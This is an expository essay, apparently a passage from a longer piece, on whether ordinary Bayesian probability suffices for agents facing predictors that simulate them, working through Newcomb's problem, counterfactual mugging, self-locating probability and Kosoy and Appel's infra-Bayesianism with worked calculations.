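# Whether ordinary Bayesian probability is enough for reasoning about agents that simulate you

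## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. You face two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor forecast, before you came in, that you would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor forecast that you would take both. You know all of this, and you know that the predictor is hardly ever wrong. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers.

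| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes compares the payoffs within each column of the table. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that nearly all previous players who did so left with $1,000,000, while nearly all who took both left with $1,000. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. They were still split in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

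A predictor might forecast your choice from your habits, from a study of people like you, or by running a copy of you. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, used the last version when she told the story to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. Her predictor has a computer big enough to simulate you. To decide which boxes to take, you need some model of it, and Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel doubt that ordinary probability can supply one to any agent that could really exist. Their alternative is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and an agent judges a plan by how well it does under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan. Others think ordinary probability is enough if the agent has a sensible rule for turning beliefs into choices.

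### The ordinary Bayesian agent

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how its surroundings might behave, each precise enough to give a probability to everything the agent could observe. Before observing anything, the agent also gives each hypothesis a probability, and these probabilities are its prior. After each observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

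Suppose you have two hypotheses about the predictor, that it is right 99% of the time and that it guesses by tossing a fair coin, and you give each a probability of 1/2. You watch ten strangers play, and the predictor is right about all ten. The probability of that is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904, if the predictor is accurate, and about 0.001 if it tosses a coin. After rescaling so that the probabilities of the two hypotheses sum to 1, you give the accurate predictor a probability of about 0.999. You then choose the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

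"Option" here can mean either an action, which is what you do on one occasion, or a policy, which specifies what you would do after each possible observation, including those you never make. The distinction matters little in Newcomb's problem as told above, because you see nothing informative before you choose. It does matter in a card game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. Alice draws a card, which is High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that the card is High. The higher his probability, the more Alice pays, from nothing if he is sure the card is Low, to 25 cents if he is at one half, to a dollar if he is sure it is High.

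If Alice draws Low, showing it costs her nothing, so it looks like the best action when considered alone. But Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks, and if she is the kind of player who shows her Low cards, he will take a hidden card to be High. Her policy of showing Low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while a policy of never showing costs 25. Bob responds to what Alice would have done with the other card as well as to what she does with this one. An environment that depends on your policy in this way, as any environment with a predictor does, is called policy-dependent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out that most theory of reinforcement learning (programs that learn from rewards by trial and error) assumes instead that the environment reacts only to the actions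 you take.

### Belief and the rule of choice

Evidential and causal decision theory use different probabilities to calculate an expected payoff. In evidential decision theory, you weight each outcome by its probability conditional on your act, so your act counts as evidence about the world. In causal decision theory, you count only what your act could bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal calculation in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978.

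Suppose a predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice you make. On the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. On the causal calculation, your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so your probability that it holds the million is the same number, q, for both choices. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the value of q.

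Many readers who wrote to Scientific American in 1974 objected that dominance reasoning assumes the contents of the box are probabilistically independent of your choice, when in Newcomb's problem they plainly are not. Causal decision theorists reply that a correlation between an act and a good outcome is no reason to act unless the act helps cause the outcome, and that Newcomb's problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. Some of them grant that a rational person would, before the predictor came along, cultivate a disposition to take one box, but they still consider the act itself irrational.

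The evidential and the causal agent can hold the same beliefs about how accurate the predictor is and how it works, and differ only in how they use those beliefs to choose. So when a Bayesian agent gets only $1,000, the fault may lie in its probabilities or in its decision rule, and its winnings alone don't show which.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, also keeps ordinary probabilities but uses another decision rule. An agent that follows it takes the action that would have seemed best before it observed anything, so in the card game Alice keeps her Low card hidden. *Embedded Agency* notes that this rule makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise. Kosoy told Filan that the theory had no full mathematical definition until infra-Bayesianism provided one. She also said that evidential decision theory takes one box but goes wrong in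 other problems with a predictor.

Infra-Bayesianism changes both the form of beliefs and the rule for choosing, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. An infra-Bayesian agent that takes one box does better than a causal decision theorist, but this doesn't show that it does better than a Bayesian who compares whole policies.

### Three questions about one predictor

Someone who asks whether probability can handle a predictor may mean whether a probability distribution can describe the problem. An outsider writes down the set-up, including the predictor's accuracy, and looks for a distribution that fits it, perhaps a different one for each policy you might adopt. The answer does not depend on how much computing power anyone has.

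The question may instead be whether a real agent can represent the true predictor as one of the many hypotheses in its prior. A problem is realizable for an agent if the agent's prior gives the true environment positive probability, however small; game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth". If the prior gives the true environment probability zero, it is misspecified, and no amount of evidence will raise that probability. Kosoy's worry, roughly, is that any predictor able to simulate an agent is too big for that agent to simulate.

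The remaining question is whether the agent can be guaranteed to learn to do well. In realizable problems, Blackwell and Dubins's "merging of opinions" theorem shows that a Bayesian agent's forecasts come to match what happens, as long as the agent keeps to the same policy. Guarantees about payoff usually bound regret, which is the payoff a learner loses over time compared with a stated benchmark.

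A misspecified prior is only sometimes harmful. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the critics' case, gives two examples with a coin. A Bayesian agent believes that the tosses are independent, with some fixed bias, and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the prior excludes the true pattern, but the forecast still settles at 1/2, which is tolerable and the best those hypotheses allow. The agent does worse if the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. At the end of every long run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, which then doesn't appear at all in the next run. It corrects itself slowly,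 and takes longer to do so in each successive run.

One can consistently hold that a probability distribution fully describes Newcomb's problem and that no real agent's prior contains the predictor. One can also hold, citing the alternating coin, that an agent may do tolerably well without the truth in its prior. Kosoy deliberately treats these questions together. She told Filan that coping with predictors is a special case of coping with a world too complex to describe in full, because you cannot predict an agent that predicts you.

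### Where the proposal came from

The idea of using sets of probabilities is much older than infra-Bayesianism. It is a way to represent what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where an agent has no grounds to assign probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a standard example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in a proportion you don't know. The chance of drawing red is 1/3. The chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and you may feel that picking one number in that range would be making something up.

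A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, which you can use as a single hypothesis without picking one of them. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it, and "closed" means that it includes its own boundary. For the urn, the set contains every distribution that gives red 1/3 and splits the other 2/3 between blue and yellow.

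Ellsberg's urn also led to an argument about choice. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If people maximize expected payoff, no single distribution fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Defenders of credal sets take this as evidence that reasonable people do not always have exact probabilities. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offered another explanation in 2009. Anyone who offers you a bet probably has some advantage over you, and a person used to such offers may treat the odds as rigged. If that suspicion is modeled as a game, ordinary exact probabilities yield the same choices.

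John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value. From 1974 on, the philosopher Isaac Levi represented a state of belief by a convex set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes him as saying that a refusal to give an exact probability may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. Peter Walley combined the scattered mathematics into a general theory of statistics in his 1991 book. In economics, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 which conditions on a person's preferences are equivalent to judging each option by its lowest expected payoff across a set of distributions.

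Kosoy told Filan that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she had her idea. In a series of posts that began in 2020, she and Appel brought imprecise probability into the theory of reinforcement learning, where an agent acts repeatedly and has to learn as it goes. They also generalized the sets, because plain credal sets gave them no way to update on evidence without reversing earlier plans.

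*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) later gave the proposal a more conventional mathematical form. A model assigns to each action a convex set of distributions over outcomes, and on each round nature may pick any distribution in that set, in response to everything that has happened so far. One example in the paper is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but its model has only a set of distributions for the people in the house, because they may change their behaviour in response to the robot's.

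### The two claims

When Filan asked Kosoy why she needed new mathematics, she gave the critics' answer that "normal probability theory is kind of the problem here". A real agent can work only with hypotheses that it has enough computing power to compute. A Bayesian agent gives all its probability to such hypotheses, so it is certain that the world is computationally simple, and the world is not. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief", and she thinks no choice of prior fixes it, because any mixture of easily computed hypotheses is itself easy to compute. A set of distributions can describe the part of the world an agent knows and leave the rest unspecified. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is zero. The set of all distributions with that property doesn't constrain the odd-numbered bits, which may be arbitrarily complicated. An infra-Bayesian agent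 has a prior over many such sets, and if the real world lies inside one of them, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

No single author defends ordinary probability in exactly this dispute, but existing arguments, several of them in *Embedded Agency*, can be combined into a strong defence. If Newcomb's problem states the predictor's accuracy, a probability distribution can describe it, and an agent that still chooses badly needs a better decision rule. A Bayesian can answer the charge of dogmatism by treating hypotheses as rival forecasters that the agent trusts to different degrees, rather than as candidates for the whole truth. If forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, Bayes' rule guarantees that the agent's total score never falls behind any one forecaster's by more than a fixed amount, which depends only on the agent's initial trust in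 that forecaster. For a forecaster with a prior probability of 1/1,000, that amount is about ten bits, however long the sequence runs and whether or not the prior includes the truth.

On this view, the agent assumes that its competitors are computable, but not that the world is. The guarantee covers only forecasts, and the comparable results for actions assume realizability. For actions, a defender can point to reflective oracles, a construction by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano that gives agents priors that can include other agents as powerful as themselves.

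## Describing a known predictor with ordinary probability

Suppose you know how the predictor works and how often it is right. A defender of ordinary probability then needs only a short recipe. List the policies you could adopt. For each policy, write down how probable every outcome would be if you had that policy and the predictor responded to it. Then adopt the policy with the highest expected payoff. If P(o | π) is the probability of outcome o under policy π, and u(o) is what that outcome pays you, the value of the policy is

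V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × u(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The predictor affects this formula in only one way: P(o | π) may depend on any part of your policy, including what you would do in situations that never arise.

### One distribution for each policy

In Newcomb's problem, let p be the predictor's accuracy, and assume it is the same for players who take one box and players who take both. Taking only the opaque box has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000. Taking both has an expected payoff of $1,000 plus (1 − p) × $1,000,000, since the opaque box then contains the $1,000,000 only if the predictor was wrong.

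| Accuracy p | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Taking one box is the better policy when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. The threshold is barely above chance because the million is a thousand times the sum in the transparent box.

A predictor's accuracy can depend on your policy. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers a predictor that runs three simulations of you and goes with the majority. Suppose that you and each simulation decide by separate random draws, taking only the opaque box with probability x. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³, so your expected payoff is $1,000,000 times that, plus $1,000 × (1 − x) from sometimes taking the transparent box too. The best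 x is about 0.9998. If only one simulation takes both boxes, the majority doesn't change, so taking both very occasionally earns you about eight cents more on average than always taking one. The same method works here without change, even though the accuracy depends on your policy and the copies don't always choose alike.

### Deciding before the coin lands

Counterfactual mugging is a harder test of the recipe, because you see something informative before you choose. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $10,000, provided it forecast that you would pay the $100 on heads. You know all this, and the forecast is always right.

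If your policy is to pay, you lose $100 half the time and gain $10,000 half the time, so the policy is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950. A policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the recipe favours paying. It still does if the predictor makes mistakes, as long as its accuracy is above 50.5%. At 75% accuracy, paying is worth $3,700 and refusing is worth $1,250.

Now suppose you decide only after seeing the coin. It lands heads, and the predictor asks for the money. After you apply Bayes' rule, tails has probability zero, so your options are to lose $100 or lose nothing, and you refuse. You updated your probabilities correctly. But the predictor can tell when an agent will refuse, so an agent who reasons this way gets nothing on tails.

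In most problems, choosing before you update gives the same result as choosing after. The value of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation, and in these problems each term depends only on what you do after that observation. You can therefore wait for the observation and maximize its term alone. In counterfactual mugging, the tails term depends on what you would do after heads, so you can't maximize each term separately. If you maximize the heads term alone, you forgo the $10,000 payoff after tails.

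Updateless decision theory is the recipe with probabilities taken from the agent's prior. The name is a little misleading, since an updateless agent can still act on what it sees. For example, its policy can be to carry an umbrella if the sky is dark. But it never recalculates the value of its plans to leave out possibilities that its observations have ruled out.

Many people think paying is absurd, because the coin has already landed heads and you will never receive the $10,000. A defender of paying can answer that, before the toss, almost anyone would sign a contract binding them to pay if the coin landed heads, and that a predictor who can read your policy makes the contract unnecessary. I think this argument explains well who ends up richer on average, but it doesn't prove that you should pay if you never signed anything and first hear of the game after the coin lands heads.

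Choosing whole policies also takes a lot of computation, because each policy needs its own distribution. With two actions and thirty possible observations, there are 2³⁰ policies, more than a billion.

### Which distribution belongs to a policy

The recipe assumes you know how outcomes depend on your policy. With some predictors, that is exactly what people disagree about.

Neal describes a predictor that somebody could build today. It sorts players into categories by facts such as age, birthplace and grades, and predicts that you will do what most people in your category do. It might well be right more than 50.05% of the time without simulating anyone. Neal thinks you should take both boxes, because your choice and the contents of the box are correlated through your background, which taking one box doesn't change.

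He then simplifies the problem further. Suppose the predictor surveys adults in Toronto and finds that either 80% of them take one box or 80% take both. If most take one, it puts $1,000,000 in everybody's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves every opaque box empty. You know the 80% figure but not which way the majority goes, and you think of yourself as a typical Torontonian. If you find yourself taking one box, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 that most people do the same. So if you condition on your choice, the expected payoff is $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. But whichever way the majority goes, people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. The one-boxer's favourite argument, that one-boxers end up rich, doesn't work here because everyone's opaque box has the same contents.

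Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes scoring a decision theory by how well a population would do on average if the theory were imposed on everyone, for instance through education. In the Toronto problem, the score would depend on when the lessons took place. Lessons in taking one box would get each person $1,000,000 if given before the survey, but would lose them $1,000 if given afterwards.

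Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) make a similar point in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* about a predictor that reads your DNA at birth. Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and could commit to a policy at any time after birth would still commit to taking both boxes, because no commitment changes their DNA. An evidential decision theorist would commit to taking one.

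I don't think the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem counts against ordinary probability. Both use ordinary distributions, but they disagree about which distribution goes with which policy. If the predictor runs a copy of you, most of the disagreement disappears, because your policy is an input to the predictor's computation. Under either theory, anyone who could choose a policy before the predictor made its copy would choose to take one box.

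Conditioning on a whole policy also differs from conditioning on a single act after you have updated. Evidential decision theorists usually do the latter, which loses them money in XOR blackmail, a problem about a predictor that writes blackmail letters.

### You might be the copy

The remaining case is a causal decision theorist who enters the room unprepared, after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. This person also has an ordinary probabilistic argument for taking one box.

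Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that you could base your choice on anything you like, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. A reliable predictor must therefore have a model of you so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. If you might be that copy, your decision can affect the predictor "in an ordinary, causal way". Neal (2006) had already argued, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, that you can't know that you are not the simulation, at least if you think a simulated mind is conscious.

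Suppose the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, and you assign probability 1/2 to being that simulation. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If you are the real player, taking one box costs you $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box instead of two is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, so a causal decision theorist takes one box.

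This works only if the simulation wants the real player to get the money. A simulation that cares only about its own short existence gains nothing either way, so a player with that attitude should assume they are real and, if they follow causal decision theory, take both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the real player and is never sure that it isn't real.

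Neal also doubts that anyone could simulate a human being perfectly, since quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. However, a program on a digital computer is easy to copy and run in the same artificial surroundings. He leaves open whether the right choice is the same for such a program as for a person.

Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it doesn't simulate you, and fills the opaque box with probability ½. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. The box is therefore full with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75 if you take one box, and ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = 0.25 if you take both. These probabilities give the expected payoffs of $750,000 and $251,000 in the table.

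Once you are in the room, you could be any of three people: the real player after heads, the real player after tails, or the simulated player after tails. If you give each a probability of 1/3, taking one box gains ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667. The two methods differ only by a factor of 1.5, which is the average number of players who face the choice, since there is always a real player and half the time a simulated one. Multiplying $332,667 by 1.5 gives $499,000, the difference between $750,000 and $251,000.

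### How to count yourself

The 1/3 comes from a rule for self-locating probability, which is probability about who or where you are rather than what the world is like. Cooper and colleagues call the rule generalised thirding. It says that the probability of being in a given situation is the number of times you would expect that situation to occur, divided by the expected total for all the situations you might be in. Here, each of the three situations occurs half the time, so each gets a probability of 0.5/1.5 = 1/3.

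Other people favour halfing. They argue that you were certain to find yourself in the room at least once, however the coin landed, so being there is no evidence about the coin. The probability of tails therefore stays at 1/2 and is divided equally between the real player and the simulated one, which gives a probability of 1/4 that you are the simulation. Taking one box then gains ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250. Philosophers have argued over the same choice of rules since 2000 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss determines whether a woman wakes once, or twice with no memory of the first time.

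With a million dollars at stake, both rules lead you to take one box. They can disagree if the predictor simulates you with a small probability s and otherwise guesses at random, which makes its accuracy (1 + s)/2. Under thirding, you take one box when s is above 0.001 (an accuracy above 0.5005), which matches the policy calculation. Under halfing, you take one box only when s is above roughly 0.002 (an accuracy above about 0.501). At an accuracy of 0.50075, a halfer takes both boxes and expects $500,250, while the policy of taking one box is worth $500,750. The choice of rule therefore matters, although the $500 loss is small compared with the million at stake.

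The same reasoning changes what you should do in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast only when the real coin lands tails, by simulating you seeing the coin land heads. Seeing heads then no longer proves that the real coin landed heads. You are equally likely to be the real player, who would lose $100 by paying, or the simulated one, who would win the real player $10,000 by paying. Paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same as in the policy calculation. So a person who updates on everything they see may still pay if they take seriously the possibility that they are simulated.

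Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that this agreement holds whenever all of the dependence on you runs through exact copies. In such cases, if you are a causal decision theorist who uses generalised thirding and you expect to follow the best policy, no single departure from it looks better to you. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors that don't run copies, provided the predictor's response varies smoothly with your policy.

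The converse is false, and I think this is the best reason to prefer the policy calculation. Cooper and colleagues describe twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea cooperates with probability x. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability of about 0.88, which gives her an expected payoff of about 2.19. But under the causal calculation she would also find no reason to depart from never cooperating, worth about 2.08, or from cooperating with probability 0.36, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy available to her. The causal calculation checks only whether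 a small change would help, while the policy calculation compares all the policies directly.

The self-locating approach also fails for some predictors. Cooper and colleagues prove that if a predictor's response can jump as your policy changes, there are problems in which no reasonable rule for self-locating probability supports the best policy. The approach can also fail when an agent is too sure of who it is. If two twins reason alike but wear shoes of different colours, each can look down and rule out being the other, and then the causal argument for cooperating fails. The policy calculation is unaffected because it doesn't depend on which twin you are.

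### What the predictor knows about you

So far, the problem description has specified the predictor's accuracy. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) instead derives it from what a player believes about the predictor's information.

Hoang divides the player into a part that forms beliefs and a part that acts. The believing part isn't certain what the acting part will do, and assigns probability c to taking one box. The predictor is a Bayesian with the same prior as the player, and has all of the player's data and perhaps more. It assigns its own probability w to the player taking one box, and fills the opaque box with probability w.

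The player doesn't know w, but its expected value must be c, the player's own estimate. If the player expected a better-informed version of themselves to settle on a different number on average, they should already have moved to that number. The variance v of w measures how far the player expects the predictor's extra data to move w from c.

If you take one box, this is evidence that w was high. For any given w, you take one box with probability w and the box is full with probability w, independently, so the probability of both is the average of w², which is c² + v. Divide by c, and the probability that the box is full, given that you take one, comes to c + v/c. A similar calculation gives c − v/(1 − c) if you take both. The difference between them is v/(c(1 − c)). If r is the amount in the transparent box and R the possible amount in the opaque one, the player should prefer one box exactly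 when

r/R ≤ v/(c(1 − c)).

The denominator is the variance of your choice under your beliefs, so the right-hand side is the fraction of that variance you expect the predictor's data to remove.

Suppose c is 1/2. If you think the predictor is equally likely to arrive at 0.9 or 0.1, then v is 0.16 and the right-hand side is 0.64, far above the 0.001 that the usual prizes require. Taking one box is worth $820,000 and taking both is worth $181,000. If you think it will arrive at 0.51 or 0.49, again with equal probability, the right-hand side is only 0.0004, and taking both boxes is better, at $500,800 compared with $500,200 for one. If you think the predictor knows nothing about you that you don't, v is zero and you should always take both. Two players with different priors about the same predictor's data can therefore choose differently, each correctly by their own probabilities.

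This helps the defender of ordinary probability, since Hoang needs only Bayes' rule to deal with a predictor of uncertain skill. The calculation is evidential, though, and a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept it. It also fails if you are certain what you will do. For example, if you give taking both boxes a probability of zero, the probability of a full box given that you take both is undefined.

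Hoang also proves that no agent can guarantee that it will do what it considers best. In the example, a predictor works out how likely you think you are to choose each of n boxes, then puts a prize in the lowest-numbered box to which you give a probability of 1/n or less. At least one such box always exists. You can work out which box has the prize, so you consider every other choice a mistake, yet you give a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making one. No policy can win with a probability above 1/n, because you never choose the prize box more often than that. Giving every box an equal chance achieves this maximum, so you can find a best policy by comparing policies, even though following it can mean choosing a box you consider a mistake.

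### Learning in a population of copies

Kosoy argues that copying can make ordinary Bayesian learning fail even when the agent's prior contains the true laws of physics. In one example, a population starts with one robot in state A. At each step, a robot in state A moves to state B, and a robot in state B becomes two robots, one in A and one in B, both with the original's memories.

After two steps, half the robots remember the sequence ABA and half remember ABB. After three steps, a third remember ABAB, a third ABBA and a third ABBB. The proportion that remember A as the third state falls from 1/2 at step two to 1/3 at step three, because the robots that went to B have had more descendants. No single probability distribution over histories gives both proportions.

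A Bayesian can include the copying in its hypothesis and calculate what proportion of robots will have which memories at any date. This doesn't answer Kosoy's point, which is about the usual kind of hypothesis in reinforcement learning. That kind gives the probability of an agent's next observation from its history so far, and doesn't change with the date at which somebody counts the robots.

Kosoy found that her first example doesn't establish even this, because the proportions converge as the population grows. If a robot in state B assigns probability 0.618 to being in B next and 0.382 to being in A, its forecasts match what a robot picked at random from a much later population would remember. She shows that a similar fix works whenever there are finitely many states, each reachable from the others, and the robots make no choices.

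In her second example, the robots have a choice of actions. One action duplicates every robot in state A and leaves the others alone. Another does the same for robots in state B. A third, shuffling, puts each robot in A or B with equal probability. Suppose all the robots alternate between shuffling and duplicating the As. After each duplication, two-thirds of them remember that the last shuffle put them in A. If they alternate between shuffling and duplicating the Bs, only one-third do. The physical probability of being put in A is 1/2 in both cases. So the probability that matches a typical robot's experience of the shuffle depends on what the robots do afterwards, and no hypothesis in which the environment responds only to past actions can reproduce this dependence.

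This is a good argument against a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all of that kind, but I don't think it counts against Bayesian probability itself. Once you fix the robots' policy, you get an ordinary distribution, with 2/3 under the first policy and 1/3 under the second. The environment is policy-dependent, like Newcomb's problem, and a prior over maps from policies to distributions could include it. Kosoy thinks Bayesian agents most probably can't learn such environments, but she offers no proof.

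She does claim one relevant advantage for an infra-Bayesian robot. She expects it would do well judged by any fixed way of weighting the copies, so it wouldn't have to commit to one. Anyone who finds the choice between thirding and halfing arbitrary has reason to want that.

### Why not choose policies and stay Bayesian?

Readers of Kosoy and Appel's work have asked them and their supporters why an agent shouldn't keep its Bayesian beliefs and change only its decision theory, from causal to updateless.

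In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an evidential decision theorist who assigns zero probability to a mistaken forecast. In counterfactual mugging, it pays, as does an updateless Bayesian. So if you know how the predictor works, the extra mathematics doesn't earn you more money in either problem. Infra-Bayesians have to object to an earlier step, in which the updateless agent writes down P(o | π) for a predictor that may be too complex for its prior to contain. If the agent can do that, it is unclear what a set of distributions would add.

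## Checking whether a prior can contain the predictor

To write down P(o | π) for a predictor, an agent needs a hypothesis about how the predictor behaves, and must be able to compute with it. An agent cannot specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent itself. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this limit irreflexivity, and Kosoy and Appel's objection depends on it.

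### The cost of running the predictor

A Bayesian agent combines forecasts from all its hypotheses. If it has 1,000 hypotheses and runs them one at a time for one second each, it needs at least 1,000 seconds to reach a decision. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent on a similar computer also needs at least 1,000 seconds, so a hypothesis that finishes in one second can't go through the same steps as the predictor.

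You could add a slower hypothesis that goes through those steps. But the agent would then need at least 2,000 seconds, and so would a predictor that ran a copy of the enlarged agent. The new hypothesis would describe a predictor of the agent as it was before the addition. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the agent "just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space", and she compared the problem to the self-referential paradoxes of logic.

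The same thing happens when two agents try to model each other. If a predictor called Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that would include a perfect model of Bob.

This argument may not apply to Newcomb's problem itself, because Bob doesn't need to reproduce Omega's computation if he only needs its result. "The box is full if and only if my policy is to take one box" is a short hypothesis, and Bob can work out what it implies for each of his policies without simulating anyone. The argument is stronger when Omega's behaviour depends on things about Bob that he can't summarize so easily, such as what he would do in situations he hasn't thought through, or exactly how probable he considers some event.

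### A forecaster's opposite

An exact proof is possible when the environment depends on the agent's own probabilities. Take a learner that watches a series of coin tosses and, before each toss, gives heads some probability p. The learner is deterministic, so the same tosses always lead it to the same p. The environment runs a copy of the learner, reads off p, and shows heads if p is 1/2 or less and tails otherwise. The economist John Nachbar describes such an opponent in a repeated game in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996), and points out that every forecast about the opponent is wrong by at least 1/2.

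The learner's prior must give this environment probability zero. At each toss, the learner gave the outcome it then saw a probability of at most 1/2, so it gave the first n outcomes together a probability of at most (1/2)ⁿ. Suppose its prior had given the environment some positive probability w. The environment is deterministic, so the actual outcomes have probability 1 under the correct hypothesis, and the learner must give them a probability of at least w. Then w is at most (1/2)ⁿ for every n, which is impossible for a positive number. For example, a prior probability of 1/1,000 leads to a contradiction after ten tosses, because (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024.

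This proof does not depend on how much computing power the learner has. A learner that could evaluate every hypothesis instantly would have the same gap in its prior, as long as the environment could run the learner.

The missing environment need not be complicated, either. The learner that assumes a fixed unknown bias starts with a probability of 1/2 for heads, so the environment shows heads. The probability rises to 2/3, so the environment shows tails, which brings it back to 1/2. This continues forever, so this learner's opposite is a coin that alternates between heads and tails.

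You could repair the learner by giving the alternating coin a prior probability of 1/2. Its first forecast for heads is then 0.75, so the environment shows tails, which refutes the new hypothesis. The environment then shows heads twice, followed by tails and heads in turn. The repaired learner can now handle the old environment, but the environment that does the opposite of its new forecasts produces a different sequence.

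Environments like these are easy to program. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, define a class of environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would hypothetically do. They propose testing agents in many of these environments to estimate how well the agents reflect on themselves.

A Bayesian learner's total score is guaranteed never to fall far behind that of any forecaster in its prior. This guarantee still holds here, but it does little to defend ordinary probability. The learner loses at least one bit per toss, so every forecaster in its prior must also lose at least about one bit per toss in the long run, which is no better than forecasting 1/2 every time.

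Using a set of distributions instead of a single prior does not improve the forecast. If an infra-Bayesian learner has to announce a single probability, the environment can run that learner too and contradict it. The learner could instead announce the set of all distributions over the next toss, which always contains the true one, but only because it rules nothing out. Declining to commit to a single probability helps only if the agent can act on that, for example by refusing to bet, as in the two-question bet discussed later.

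### When the best reply lies outside the class

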